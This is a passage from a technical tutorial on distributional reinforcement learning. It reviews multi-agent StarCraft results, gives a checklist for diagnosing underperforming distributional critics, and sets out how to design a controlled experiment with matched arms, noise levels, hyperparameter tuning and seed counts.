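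Win rates also exaggerate some of the differences, because the agents learn to maximise their score, the total reward in a battle. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, DMIX won far more often than QMIX but scored slightly less, 19.70 against 20.16. Enemy shields regenerate on that map, so a team can collect extra reward by letting enemies recover and damaging them again. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing average scores.

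The agents differed in network size as well as in what they predicted. The researchers chose each network's size separately for each map, and the distributional agent had the larger network in 29 of the 38 comparisons. On MMM2, for example, DDN's hidden layers had 512 units and VDN's had 64. Size can't explain all the gains, though. In six comparisons the networks were equally large, and the distributional agent won by 10, 34 and 37 percentage points in three of them and tied in the others. On the corridor map, DMIX beat QMIX by 53 points with a network a quarter of the size. The optimisers followed those of DQN and implicit quantile networks, which suggests that the optimisers differed too.

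On the first five maps, independent learners gained the least from return distributions, 12 points on average, compared with 27 for VDN, 23 for QMIX and 14 for QPLEX. They should have gained the most if return distributions mainly helped agents cope with teammates whose actions they can't see. The result fits better with the idea that the distributional loss improves the network's features, but it isn't decisive, because two of the maps were too hard for any independent learner.

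DDN and the distributional independent learner also compared only one random quantile of the prediction with one of the target at each update. DDN still did best on most maps, so the gain doesn't depend on comparing many quantiles at once. Neither paper tests a mean-only team with HL-Gauss or a similar loss, so it's unclear whether the loss alone would produce the gain.

### Noise in the shared reward

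The DFAC experiments added no noise to the StarCraft battles. *Noise Distribution Decomposition based Multi-Agent Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Geng, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) added five kinds of noise to the team's reward. All averaged 0, but their shapes ranged from a simple bell curve to a mixture of skewed and flat distributions.

Their method first models the noisy team reward. Each agent's network outputs a bell curve of possible rewards, and a weighted mixture of these curves has to match the rewards the team received. Each agent then learns a return distribution from its own curve. The weights can't be negative, so an agent that improves its own average shouldn't lower the team's average.

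Many different sets of curves can produce the same mixture. In one test, the method split noise centred on 0 into three curves with averages of 5.4, −0.5 and −4.4 and roughly equal weights. If those curves belonged to three agents, one would seem to do well and another badly only because of noise that neither caused. Geng and colleagues therefore add one penalty that keeps the curves' averages close together and another that keeps the weights similar. When they removed the penalty on averages in one task, their method did worse than the best mean-only baseline.

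That baseline was MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. The other baselines were VDN, QMIX, and the actor-critic methods MADDPG and MATD3. All four learn only average returns. The tasks were ten StarCraft maps and five simpler ones in which two or three agents move around or communicate. The table shows scores under Gaussian noise, with higher scores being better.

| Task | MAPPO, no noise | MAPPO, noise | New method, noise |
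|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | −2.39 | −8.23 | −1.47 |
| Crypto | −3.68 | −28.90 | −11.77 |
| Reference | −36.14 | −40.65 | −36.33 |
| Spread | −91.64 | −93.58 | −94.94 |
| StarCraft, 3 marines | 12.11 | 8.27 | 11.64 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 4.98 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| StarCraft, 3 stalkers against 3 zealots | 0.00 | 2.76 | 4.79 |

The new method scored higher than MAPPO in 67 of the 75 combinations of task and noise, and had the best score of all six methods in 53. VDN scored 4.55 with eight marines, far above both methods in the table. Geng and colleagues don't say how many training runs the averages cover.

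The last row of the table shows that the noise-free score isn't always a ceiling. MAPPO scored 0.00 with clean rewards and 2.76 with noisy ones, so something other than noise was limiting its score. The new method may have overcome that problem as well as the noise. Geng and colleagues give no noise-free scores for their own method, so we can't compute its robustness ratio.

The experiments also can't show how much the return distributions contributed, because none of the baselines learned return distributions and the new method has other features that could affect the results. It gives each agent a separate reward, adds two penalties, and trains partly on artificial rewards from a diffusion model, a type of generative network. Choosing actions with a risk-sensitive rule was optional and made no consistent difference. In 15 combinations of task and noise, acting on the average return gave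 the best mean score 5 times, as often as the most successful of the six risk-sensitive rules.

### A teammate's mistake or bad luck

A low return can come from a teammate that is still exploring, as well as from noise in the reward. In the example of the robots and the table, if the teammate fails to lift one time in ten because it is trying other actions, lifting returns 9 on average. If working alone always returns 9.5, a robot that learns only average returns will give up on lifting, even though lifting would return 10 once the teammate stopped exploring.

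Hysteretic Q-learning deals with this by taking smaller steps when an outcome is worse than its estimate. With a step size of 0.1 for better outcomes and 0.01 for worse ones, the estimate for lifting settles near 9.9, so the robot keeps lifting. But if the failures come from a strap that slips one time in ten, the true average stays at 9. The estimate still settles near 9.9, and the robot wrongly turns down the certain 9.5.

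According to Sun and colleagues, Lyu and Amato (2020) combined hysteretic learning with implicit quantile networks in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to try to distinguish poor coordination from randomness in the environment. Their method adjusts the size of each update according to how likely the new outcome is under the distribution the agent has already learned. If slips have always been common, a return of 0 is likely and the agent should learn from it normally. If a return of 0 is very unlikely, a teammate may be trying something new, and the agent can give that return less weight.

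This method uses the learned distribution for more than its average, so the proof that some distributional learners match mean-only ones doesn't apply. But a teammate that explores at a steady rate produces the same returns as a strap that slips at that rate, so no critic can distinguish the two using returns alone. The agent needs to observe its teammate's actions or notice whether failures become rarer as exploration declines.

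### Unit deaths as an extra training signal

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics*, argue that predicted return distributions are unreliable early in training, when the agents have explored little. They add a signal that doesn't depend on those predictions, the number of agents that have died. For each state s followed by s′, they compute

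B(s) = agents dead at s + γ_B × B(s′),

with γ_B = 0.5. The training loss penalises a team when B fails to shrink by a set fraction at each step. Suppose 0, 1 and then 2 units are dead in the last three states of a battle. B is 2 in the last state, 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 in the one before, and 1 in the one before that. If B should shrink by 10 percent per step, it should have gone from 1 to at most 0.9. It rose to 2, so the penalty for that step is 1.1.

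The new loss improved on DMIX on hard StarCraft maps, and the method also did well in a driving simulator with ten cars. These results don't show that distributions help, because every baseline on the hard maps was already distributional or sensitive to risk. The method also uses each agent's predicted return distribution to set the weights of its network's first layer. Hazra and colleagues injected no noise and don't report the number of seeds. When they added the loss to mean-only QMIX on easy maps, it helped there too, "albeit marginally", so using deaths as a training signal doesn't require a distributional critic.

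### How random StarCraft battles are

Most of these papers use SMAC, but its battles may be too predictable to test how agents handle randomness. Geng and colleagues note that StarCraft battles, unlike the simpler tasks, don't start each episode from random positions. The opponent also follows fixed, hand-written rules, which a team can learn to exploit. On the corridor map with two zealots, DDN's agents took advantage of the enemies' short sight range to lure a few away from the group at a time. This takes skill, but it depends on the opponent responding the same way every time.

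In 2022, Ellis and colleagues found that the original StarCraft tasks had too little randomness. A policy given only the current time step, with no information about the battle, could win a fair share of fights on many maps. Plain Atari games also have too little randomness. The researchers' revised benchmark, SMACv2, randomises unit types and starting positions.

Teammates that explore and learn still add randomness during training on the original maps, so DFAC's results may come partly from handling that randomness better. But Sun and colleagues didn't vary the amount of randomness, and Geng and colleagues added different kinds of noise but had no plain distributional baseline. Training VDN and DDN with equally large networks on both versions of the benchmark would show whether DDN's lead grows when the battles become less predictable.

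## Diagnose a distributional learner that does worse

On one StarCraft map, replacing QPLEX with its distributional version cut the win rate from 78 to 59 percent. A drop like that may come from learning the distribution or from an ordinary bug, so it makes sense to look for bugs first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces an exploding value loss to badly scaled targets, a learning rate that is too high, or a missing terminal mask, the flag that stops the learner from adding predicted rewards after an episode ends. These faults harm mean-only critics too, so if a mean-only critic works in the same code, one of the problems below is more likely.

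### A grid that is too narrow or too coarse

Suppose a categorical grid runs from 0 to 10 and an action returns 0 or 20 with equal chance. The projection moves the 20 to 10, the top of the grid, so the critic learns an average of 5 instead of 10, and more data won't correct it. If another action always returns 8, the agent chooses that one and gets 2 less on average than it would from the first.

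When the value grid is too narrow, bootstrapping makes the error worse. If every step pays 1 and γ is 0.99, the true return of an endless episode is 100. On C51's grid, which ends at 10, predictions rise to 10 and stop there, because the projection cuts the next target, 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, back to 10. All actions that keep the episode going then look equally good, and probability piles up on the last grid value. Logging how much target probability falls outside the grid before projection can reveal this directly.

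Some clipping may be harmless. Bellemare and colleagues chose the range of −10 to 10 after preliminary tests on their five tuning games, and it worked well even though returns above 10 all count as equal. To their surprise, similar clipping made DQN significantly worse in most games.

Rescaling the rewards is safer than clipping the returns because it doesn't change which action is best. Halving the rewards in the first example turns the returns into 0 or 10, which fit the grid. The critic still learns an average of 5, but this is now correct and higher than the sure return, which has fallen from 8 to 4.

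Widening the grid also prevents clipping, but it makes the grid coarser unless the network gets more outputs. With 51 values, going from ±10 to ±100 increases the spacing from 0.4 to 4. In the tuning experiment, adding grid values always raised C51's scores, but the range stayed the same, so the extra values made the grid finer. The 51-value version did best and beat DQN in all five games, although Bellemare and colleagues had thought the network might run out of capacity.

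HL-Gauss also needs a range, although it learns only averages. In *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Osa and Harada (2026) let the critic learn the ends of its range during training. Minimising the cross-entropy alone doesn't work, because the range can become so wide that every target falls into one bin. The loss is then zero, and the critic learns nothing. Their full loss also penalises the width of the range and any target probability outside it. When they removed the width penalty, the range grew out of control.

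Chang and colleagues tested the learned range on 11 simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. It did about as well as a fixed range of ±100 on most tasks and clearly better on some humanoid tasks. In some tasks it kept widening as the agent improved, so no single range would have suited the whole run. On two other tasks, neither version did better than a critic trained with squared error. They suspect the cross-entropy loss was the cause, so a categorical critic may do poorly for reasons other than its grid.

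Robotics researchers disagree about how much trouble the range causes. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, found that a categorical critic helped in most cases and that its range wasn't particularly hard to tune. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FastDSAC*, consider the range a burden when reward scales differ between tasks, and use a bell-curve critic instead. Their agent's returns were about 1.8 and 3.5 times FastTD3's on two difficult humanoid tasks, but the agent also explored differently, so the critic may not account for all of the improvement.

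### Averages that settle while distributions jump

The earlier convergence argument assumed a fixed policy. Bellemare and colleagues give a two-state example in which the agent instead always picks the action with the highest average return. The start state leads to the second state without any reward. There, action A ends the episode with a return of 0, and action B ends it with a return of 1 + ε or −1 + ε, equally likely, where ε is a small positive number. B's average return is therefore higher by ε.

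With ε = 0.01, B returns 1.01 or −0.99. Suppose the critic predicts both outcomes 0.02 too low, at 0.99 and −1.01. The predicted average is then −0.01, so the agent prefers A, and the next update replaces B's two outcomes with A's certain return of 0 in the start state's distribution. Without discounting, that distribution is now wrong by a Wasserstein distance of 1, fifty times the original error, although its average is wrong by only 0.01.

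With exact updates, the averages converge because each update multiplies their largest possible error by γ, but the distributions may never converge if two actions tie. Suppose ε is 0, and the agent breaks the tie by choosing B when the start state's predicted return is a certain 0 and choosing A otherwise. The prediction then alternates forever between a certain 0 and an equal chance of 1 or −1. This rule is contrived, but small errors in a network could break ties just as arbitrarily.

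An agent that acts on averages loses little by confusing two actions of nearly equal value. Jumps in the predicted distribution matter more if the agent also uses it to judge risk, or if the changing targets disturb features that other predictions need. Bellemare and colleagues left open whether this happens in practice. One can check by plotting the predicted averages and spreads for a fixed batch of states during training. If only the spreads jump, the next test is to freeze the policy and keep training the critic. If the spreads then settle, greedy choice was the cause, and a consistent rule for breaking ties may help. Bellemare and colleagues also suggest studying policies that choose at random, which could change more gradually.

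### Quantiles that shrink together or drift apart

A quantile critic can learn too narrow a return distribution even when the policy is fixed. In *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained an implicit quantile network on a chain of four states. Only the last step gave a reward, drawn from two bell curves centred on −2 and 2. Apart from discounting, every state should have had the same return distribution, but the network's prediction for the start of the chain was too narrow.

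The Huber loss can shrink the spread of the learned distribution. Suppose the next state's 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles are −0.4 and 0.4, with no reward or discounting. The plain quantile loss would reproduce these values. The Huber version is quadratic for errors below its threshold, here 1, so the lower quantile settles at −0.2, where 0.75 times its distance from −0.4 equals 0.25 times its distance from 0.4. By symmetry, the upper quantile settles at 0.2. One state further back, the estimates are −0.1 and 0.1. A lower threshold or larger rewards would reduce the effect.

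Zhang and colleagues instead add a correction to the targets. The correction raises high quantiles and lowers low ones without changing their average, and it fades during training. They tested it on a simulated boat that had to avoid ten obstacles among eddies. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Agent | Reached goal (%) | Collided (%) | Ran out of time (%) |
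|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 67.2 ± 4.8 | 32.7 ± 4.8 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Implicit quantiles | 64.8 ± 22.7 | 21.9 ± 9.5 | 13.3 ± 29.5 |
| Implicit quantiles, corrected | 83.2 ± 1.2 | 16.5 ± 1.1 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |

A single bad run explains why implicit quantiles appear slightly worse than DQN. Five percentages that average 13.3 can have a standard deviation of 29.7 only if four of them are 0, so one run must have timed out in about 66 percent of its episodes. The other four reached the goal at least 72 percent of the time on average, which is better than DQN. The uncorrected critic's main fault was unreliable training, which the average alone doesn't show.

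Extreme quantiles can also be unstable. Cheng and Zhang note that they may be sensitive to small disturbances when rewards near the ends of the range are rare. If one of 32 return values is 320 too high, it raises the average by 10. Zhang and colleagues suspect this kind of instability in the Atari game *Name This Game*, where their agent's scores fluctuated and ended low, while C51, which uses a fixed grid, kept scoring high. A simple test is to leave out the most extreme quantiles and see whether the preferred action changes.

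Choosing the action with the highest prediction also favours predictions that are too high. If two actions both return 0 and each prediction is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance, the higher prediction averages 0.5. According to *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), distributional critics inherit this bias from Q-learning, and it can affect whole regions of the predicted distribution. The usual remedy is to train two critics and use the lower prediction. Seo and colleagues found that this generally helped in networks without layer normalisation (rescaling of the signals inside the network), but they advise tuning the choice for each task.

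Critics based on diffusion models, which generate returns by gradually removing noise, can lose the distribution's shape in another way. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics* that small errors from each bootstrapped update add up and turn the prediction into a bell curve. At γ = 0.99, the total variance of independent errors of equal size is about 50 times that of one error, which could be enough to merge two peaks. They instead train the model to learn the return at each cumulative probability, which kept the peaks apart in a small example.

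### Decisions that come too often

Each decision matters less to a robot that makes 1,000 a second than to one that makes ten. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that holds one action for a short time h and then returns to its usual policy. As h shrinks, the policy determines nearly all of the return, so the return distributions of all actions converge to the same distribution.

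As h, the time an action lasts, shrinks, the actions' average returns get closer together faster than the rest of their return distributions do. Steady motion changes the state in proportion to h, while random motion, like that of a share price, spreads it in proportion to √h. In one of their examples, an object either stays still or drifts at a speed of 10 while also moving randomly. The reward is its position, and the episode lasts 10 units of time. If the policy is to stay still, moving for time h before following it raises the average return by about 100h and gives the return a standard deviation of about 10√h.

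| Time between decisions, h | Difference in average return | Standard deviation | Tries until the standard error equals the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

Mean-only learners have the same problem, and an existing remedy is to learn the difference between an action's average return and the policy's, divided by h. In the example, this scaled difference is about 100 at any decision rate. Dividing a whole return distribution by h doesn't work as well, because its standard deviation becomes 10/√h, or 1,000 at h = 0.0001.

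Wiltzer and colleagues therefore divide the superiority by √h. They define the superiority as the action's quantiles minus the policy's quantiles at the same cumulative probabilities. If the policy's two quantiles are −1 and 1 and the action's are −0.9 and 1.3, the superiority has quantiles 0.1 and 0.3. At h = 0.01, dividing by √h turns these into 1 and 3. The division doesn't change which action has the highest average.

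The method was tested on simulated option trading, where the agent repeatedly decides whether to hold an option or exercise it, using price models for ten stocks and ten random seeds. Dividing by √h gave the best returns at all but the two lowest decision rates, where it came close. At 35 decisions per second, QR-DQN had trouble distinguishing between holding the option and exercising it immediately, even though exercising in the start state gave the lowest possible return, 0.

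The scaling seems to have mattered more than the distribution. When both divided by h, a mean-only method and a distributional one performed almost identically. The best agent divided by √h, but the experiment included no mean-only method with that scaling, so it can't show whether learning a distribution was necessary for the best agent's performance. That agent's averages still merge, only more slowly. Where the task allows it, holding each action for several steps is a simpler remedy.

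### Tasks where the average is enough

Sometimes a distributional critic works as intended and still doesn't help. In *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026) trained the same flow critic on recorded robot data with either average or distributional targets. On two maze tasks, average targets gave success rates of 52 and 86 percent, against 30 and 74 percent for distributional targets. The two versions tied on the other two tasks. Both learned similar average returns, and the distributional version predicted more spread, as it should. Both used the same settings, which may have favoured the average-target version if they were originally chosen for it.

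Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, trained robots to make small corrections to a fixed policy. A critic trained with squared error learned at least as fast as C51 and two quantile critics. They explain this by showing that the corrections shift the average of the critic's predictions. However, they measured how much predicted averages vary across 1,024 situations, which is weak evidence about how much returns vary within one situation. Starting with experience from the fixed policy did speed up learning, as did normalising the critic's layers.

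### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Probability piles up at an end of the grid | Range too narrow | Log target probability outside the grid, then rescale rewards |
| Predictions are much wider than actual returns | Grid too coarse | Double the number of grid values |
| Averages are steady but distributions jump | Greedy choice between nearly equal actions | Freeze the policy and keep training the critic |
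| Quantiles shrink towards the average | Huber threshold too high for the rewards | Lower it and compare with recorded returns |
| A few quantiles control the average | Unstable extremes | Recompute the average without them |
| Predicted averages exceed actual returns | Overestimation | Use the lower of two critics |
| One run fails and the others do well | Unreliable training | Plot every run separately |
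| Actions look more alike at shorter time steps | Decisions too frequent | Hold each action for several steps |
| Rare outcomes are missing from the average | Too few quantiles | Add quantiles |
| The mean-only learner wins when nothing is random | Quantile steps that don't shrink with the error | Replay saved states to confirm there is no noise |
| The learner fails only with simple fixed features | Too few features | Add features or train a network |
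| Two peaks persist and the agent repeats mistakes | Hidden state | Add memory |
| The distribution is accurate but scores don't improve | The task needs only averages | Try squared error and HL-Gauss |

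## Run a comparison that isolates the effect

If a distributional learner beats a mean-only one on a noisy task, the cause may be a different loss, optimiser or network, or more careful tuning. Even if learning the distribution helps, it may help just as much when nothing is random.

Comparisons that add or remove one part of an agent can easily mislead. *Rainbow* (2017) combined DQN with six improvements, including C51's return distribution. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) added each improvement to DQN by itself and removed each from the full agent. They ran each agent 100 times on four small control tasks and 10 times on five miniature Atari games. Adding only the distribution sometimes lowered scores, as on Acrobot and the miniature *Freeway*, and removing it from the full agent sometimes raised them, as on MountainCar and *Seaquest*. In the original Atari experiments,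 adding the distribution had raised scores and removing it had lowered them. But on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, agents seemed to need a distribution to do well.

DQN's results also depended on its loss function and optimiser. On all nine tasks, DQN did much better with squared error than with its usual Huber loss, and with squared error it sometimes beat the full Rainbow agent. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that Huber tended to do better with RMSProp, the original DQN's optimiser, while squared error did better with Adam. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues compared C51 with a DQN trained with Adam on 55 Atari games and found that the two agents' confidence intervals overlapped substantially.

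### Change one thing at a time

Five agents, or arms, cover the main explanations.

| Arm | Loss | What the target takes from the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Squared error | Average |
| Huber | Squared for small errors, linear for large ones | Average |
| HL-Gauss | Cross-entropy | Average, smoothed over a grid |
| C51 | Cross-entropy | Distribution on the same grid |
| QR-DQN | Quantile loss | Distribution, as quantiles |

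Comparing Huber loss with squared error shows the effect of limiting the influence of large errors, and comparing HL-Gauss with squared error shows the effect of training by classification. The most important comparison is between C51 and HL-Gauss, because they have the same outputs and loss, but only C51 passes a distribution back from state to state.

HL-Gauss also smooths its targets, which C51 doesn't, so it is worth adding two-hot as a sixth arm. Two-hot differs from C51 only in passing back an average instead of a distribution. The choice between two-hot and HL-Gauss matters because C51 beat two-hot but lost to HL-Gauss in the Atari experiments of Farebrother and colleagues. This suggests that passing back the distribution helped somewhat, but smoothing an average helped more.

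The table has no matched comparison for QR-DQN, which differs from the Huber arm in both its loss and its target. A quantile learner that builds its targets from the next state's average return, like the one-step version that Rowland and colleagues tested in the tabular setting, would separate the effects of the two.

Everything else should match, including the hidden layers, optimiser and replay settings, and both categorical arms should use the same grid. Every agent should choose the action with the highest predicted average and explore at random equally often. The output layers can't all match, because the categorical arms have 51 outputs per action and the squared-error arm has one. With 512 units in the last hidden layer, that means 26,112 weights per action in the categorical arms and 512 in the squared-error arm. This doesn't affect the comparison between C51 and HL-Gauss, but it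 is a reason to try a slightly wider network in the squared-error arm.

### Add noise in steps

The comparison should vary one source of randomness over several levels, including none. For random transitions, the probability of a sticky action could be 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. For noisy rewards, the added errors should average zero, with a standard deviation of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 times the typical reward, and the agents should be scored on the clean rewards. For noisy sensors, the noise should affect both the current and the next observation. The task itself should have little randomness, or the "no noise" level will still be noisy.

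Noise can also lower the best score any agent could reach, so an agent's lead may shrink only because the range of achievable scores is narrower. One can check this by running a random policy and the strongest available policy at every noise level. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend such reference policies in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* to put scores in context. Very heavy noise may reduce every agent to random play and erase all leads, so intermediate levels are more informative than a single extreme one.

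If the task has hidden state, memory can be added as a second factor by training every arm with and without it. If C51 leads HL-Gauss by 20 points without memory but only ties it with memory, the distribution was making up for missing history, and memory is the better remedy. If C51 leads by 20 points either way, its advantage has little to do with memory.

### The lead has to grow with the noise

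If learning a return distribution helps an agent cope with noise, its lead over an agent that learns only averages should grow as noise increases. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (here, the type of critic) depends on the level of another (the noise). If both agents are tested with and without noise, the interaction is the lead with noise minus the lead without it.

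| | No noise | Noise | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only learner | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Distributional learner | 150 | 84 | 56% |
| Lead | 50 | 24 | |

The distributional learner does better in both settings, but its lead shrinks from 50 to 24 in the noisy task, an interaction of −26, so coping with noise can't be the reason for its advantage. Someone who tested only the noisy task would see a lead of 24 and might well wrongly attribute it to coping with noise.

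The robustness ratio, which Sun and colleagues used for noisy observations, agrees with the interaction here, but it has several faults. A learner with a low starting score can have a high ratio. One that falls from 50 to 45 has a ratio of 90 percent and is still the worst of the three. The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the scoring scale. Adding 100 points to every score in the table would change the ratios to 80 and 74 percent, although the agents would be the same. On MountainCar, where the learner loses a point for every step, a fall from −100 to −150 gives a ratio of 150 percent.

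The ratio can even contradict the interaction. If the distributional learner fell to 95 instead of 84, its ratio would be 63 percent, better than the mean-only learner's, but its lead would still shrink from 50 to 35 because it would have lost more points. Which measure matters depends on the application, so it is best to choose one before seeing the results and to publish the raw scores in any case.

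Even if C51's advantage over squared error grew with noise, that wouldn't show that learning the distribution was responsible. The sticky-action results of Farebrother and colleagues fit this pattern, yet HL-Gauss beat C51 with sticky actions on or off. To support the claim about distributions, C51 would have to improve relative to HL-Gauss or two-hot as noise increases.

### Tune every arm at every noise level

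Using one learning rate throughout can create a spurious interaction. A mean-only learner's estimates fluctuate more as the noise grows, so it needs a lower rate on noisier tasks.

Rowland and colleagues found that a quantile learner tolerates too high a learning rate much better than a mean-only learner does. Tuning both learners without noise and then adding it therefore mainly handicaps the mean-only one. The quantile learner's lead grows with the noise, but retuning might have prevented this. Keeping the settings fixed does show how well a learner copes with noise it wasn't tuned for, which may matter more to an engineer who can't retune after deployment. The results with and without retuning are both worth reporting.

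*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo et al., 2024) gives an example of how much tuning can matter. Rainbow lost to a newer method, SimPLe, when each agent had only 100,000 actions per game to learn from. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for this shorter training, and it beat SimPLe.

They also propose a score for deciding which settings need retuning. They rank the candidate values in each condition, take the difference between each value's best and worst rank, divide by the number of values minus one, and average the results. For example, if three learning rates rank first, second and third without noise, and third, second and first with it, the differences are 2, 0 and 2. Dividing each by 2 gives 1, 0 and 1, so the score is 0.67. A score of 0 means the order never changed, so one choice could serve for all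 noise levels.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of tuning. It trained ten algorithms on 114 fixed datasets, so its numbers may not carry over exactly to agents that collect their own experience. Scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92 percent of algorithm-dataset combinations. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 tuning trials as a practical compromise. In continuous control, that many trials achieved most of the improvement in scores, but the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to settle.

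Each arm should get the same number of tuning trials, even though C51 has a grid to tune and squared error doesn't, because extra trials raise the best observed score by luck alone. Suppose all the settings are equally good, scores have a standard deviation of 20 across seeds, and each setting gets three seeds. The best of 10 settings will look about 18 points better than it is, and the best of 30 about 24 points better. Evaluating the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this bias. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by starting its tuning seeds at 100,000, well away from its evaluation seeds. Patterson and colleagues add that the new scores measure the chosen setting fairly but don't show whether tuning found the best one. Repeating the selection on resampled tuning runs shows roughly how much the choice depends on luck.

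### Work out how many seeds you need

If scores have standard deviation s across seeds and each cell (one arm at one noise level) has n independent runs, the standard errors are

lead at one noise level: s√(2/n)

interaction: s√(4/n)

The interaction is noisier because it combines four averages instead of two. The table shows both for s = 20.

| Seeds per cell | Standard error of a lead | Standard error of the interaction |
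|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.3 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| 32 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 64 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Estimating an interaction as precisely as a lead takes twice as many seeds per cell, 64 instead of 32. With three seeds, the interaction of −26 in the example is barely larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 19 seeds per cell, a 95 percent interval would have about an 80 percent chance of excluding zero. The robustness ratios are no easier to measure, since with three seeds the difference of 4 percentage points between them has a standard error of about 16. Testing whether memory changes the interaction involves eight averages, so it takes 128 seeds per cell to reach a standard error of 5.

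Pairing the seeds can lower these numbers. If run 7 of every arm has the same starting positions and the same random noise, some of the luck cancels when we subtract one score from the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired scores, 16 pairs measure a lead as precisely as 32 independent runs per arm. Patterson and colleagues warn that setting one global seed isn't enough. A network with more outputs uses more random numbers when it starts, which changes the ones the environment draws, so the agent and the environment need separate random-number generators. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), all variants share 50 seeds, and each comparison averages the 50 differences between runs with the same seed. Once two agents start to behave differently, the same noise affects them in different situations, so the correlation may be low, and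 it is safer to measure it in a pilot than to assume it.

A standard deviation from a few runs can also be far too small, because rare failures may not have appeared yet. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5 percent of DQN runs did very badly on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. Ten runs have a 60 percent chance of including none of these failures, and an accurate average required about 30 runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds per method and reports that on two tasks the confidence interval was narrower after three seeds than after all 20, because the first few runs happened to agree.

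### Summarise the runs without hiding failures

A run's average return near the end of training is a better score than the return of its best checkpoint. The best of many fluctuating scores always overestimates performance, and the overestimate is largest for the least stable learner. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the same agent both ways on Atari, the two results differed by more than the real gap between the algorithms being compared.

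The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0, 70, 74, 76, 80, 82, 84 and 86. The ordinary mean is 69, and the interquartile mean is 78, the average of the middle four. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for summarising results across many games because a few games with huge scores can't dominate it, and it varies less between sets of runs than the median does.

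On a single noisy task, the interquartile mean can hide the effect being tested because it drops the best and worst quarters of runs. If the squared-error learner fails completely in one run out of eight and C51 never does, that may be C51's main advantage, but the interquartile mean would ignore it. The results for each task should include the ordinary mean, the share of failed runs and, if possible, every run's score.

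A bootstrap interval shows how much a summary might change with other seeds, and is unrelated to bootstrapped targets. To get one for the interaction, you draw a new set of runs from each cell, allowing repeats, and compute the interaction from them. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. With several games, you draw the runs separately within each game. With paired seeds, you draw whole seeds so that each seed's scores stay together. This method can't make up for too few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were reliable with 10 runs per game over 26 games, but too narrow with three.

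The comparison should report an interval for the difference between the two arms, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. With 32 seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 20, averages of 60 and 72 have intervals of about 53 to 67 and 65 to 79, which overlap. The interval for the difference of 12 is about 2 to 22, which excludes zero. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes this kind of interval for differences between interquartile means.

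Five arms form ten pairs. If none of the arms really differ and the tests are independent, testing each pair at the 5 percent level gives about a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive. The experimenter should therefore name the main comparison in advance, here the interaction between C51 and HL-Gauss. For the other nine, the experimenter should either use a stricter threshold or treat the results as suggestions for further tests.

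### Fit the experiment to the computer

The full design has five arms and four noise levels, or 20 cells. With 64 seeds per cell, that comes to 1,280 runs. Tuning each cell with 30 settings and three seeds per setting adds 1,800. According to Obando-Ceron and Castro, a LunarLander run takes less than two hours on an ordinary processor, so a 64-core machine could finish everything in about four days. A full Atari run takes about five days on a graphics card, so the 1,280 evaluation runs alone would take about 6,400 card-days for one game.

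On Atari, it makes more sense to keep only C51 and HL-Gauss, use two noise levels, and spread the runs over many games. With five seeds per cell on each of 26 games, and scores scaled so that the standard deviation within a game is again 20, the average interaction has a standard error of 3.5. This still takes 520 runs, and the standard error applies only to the chosen games. The choice of games can change the result. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of 10 to 15 datasets from their 57 continuous-control datasets, and in 20 to 25 percent of these subsets the winner differed from the winner on all 57. With subsets of 25, this fell to about 10 percent.
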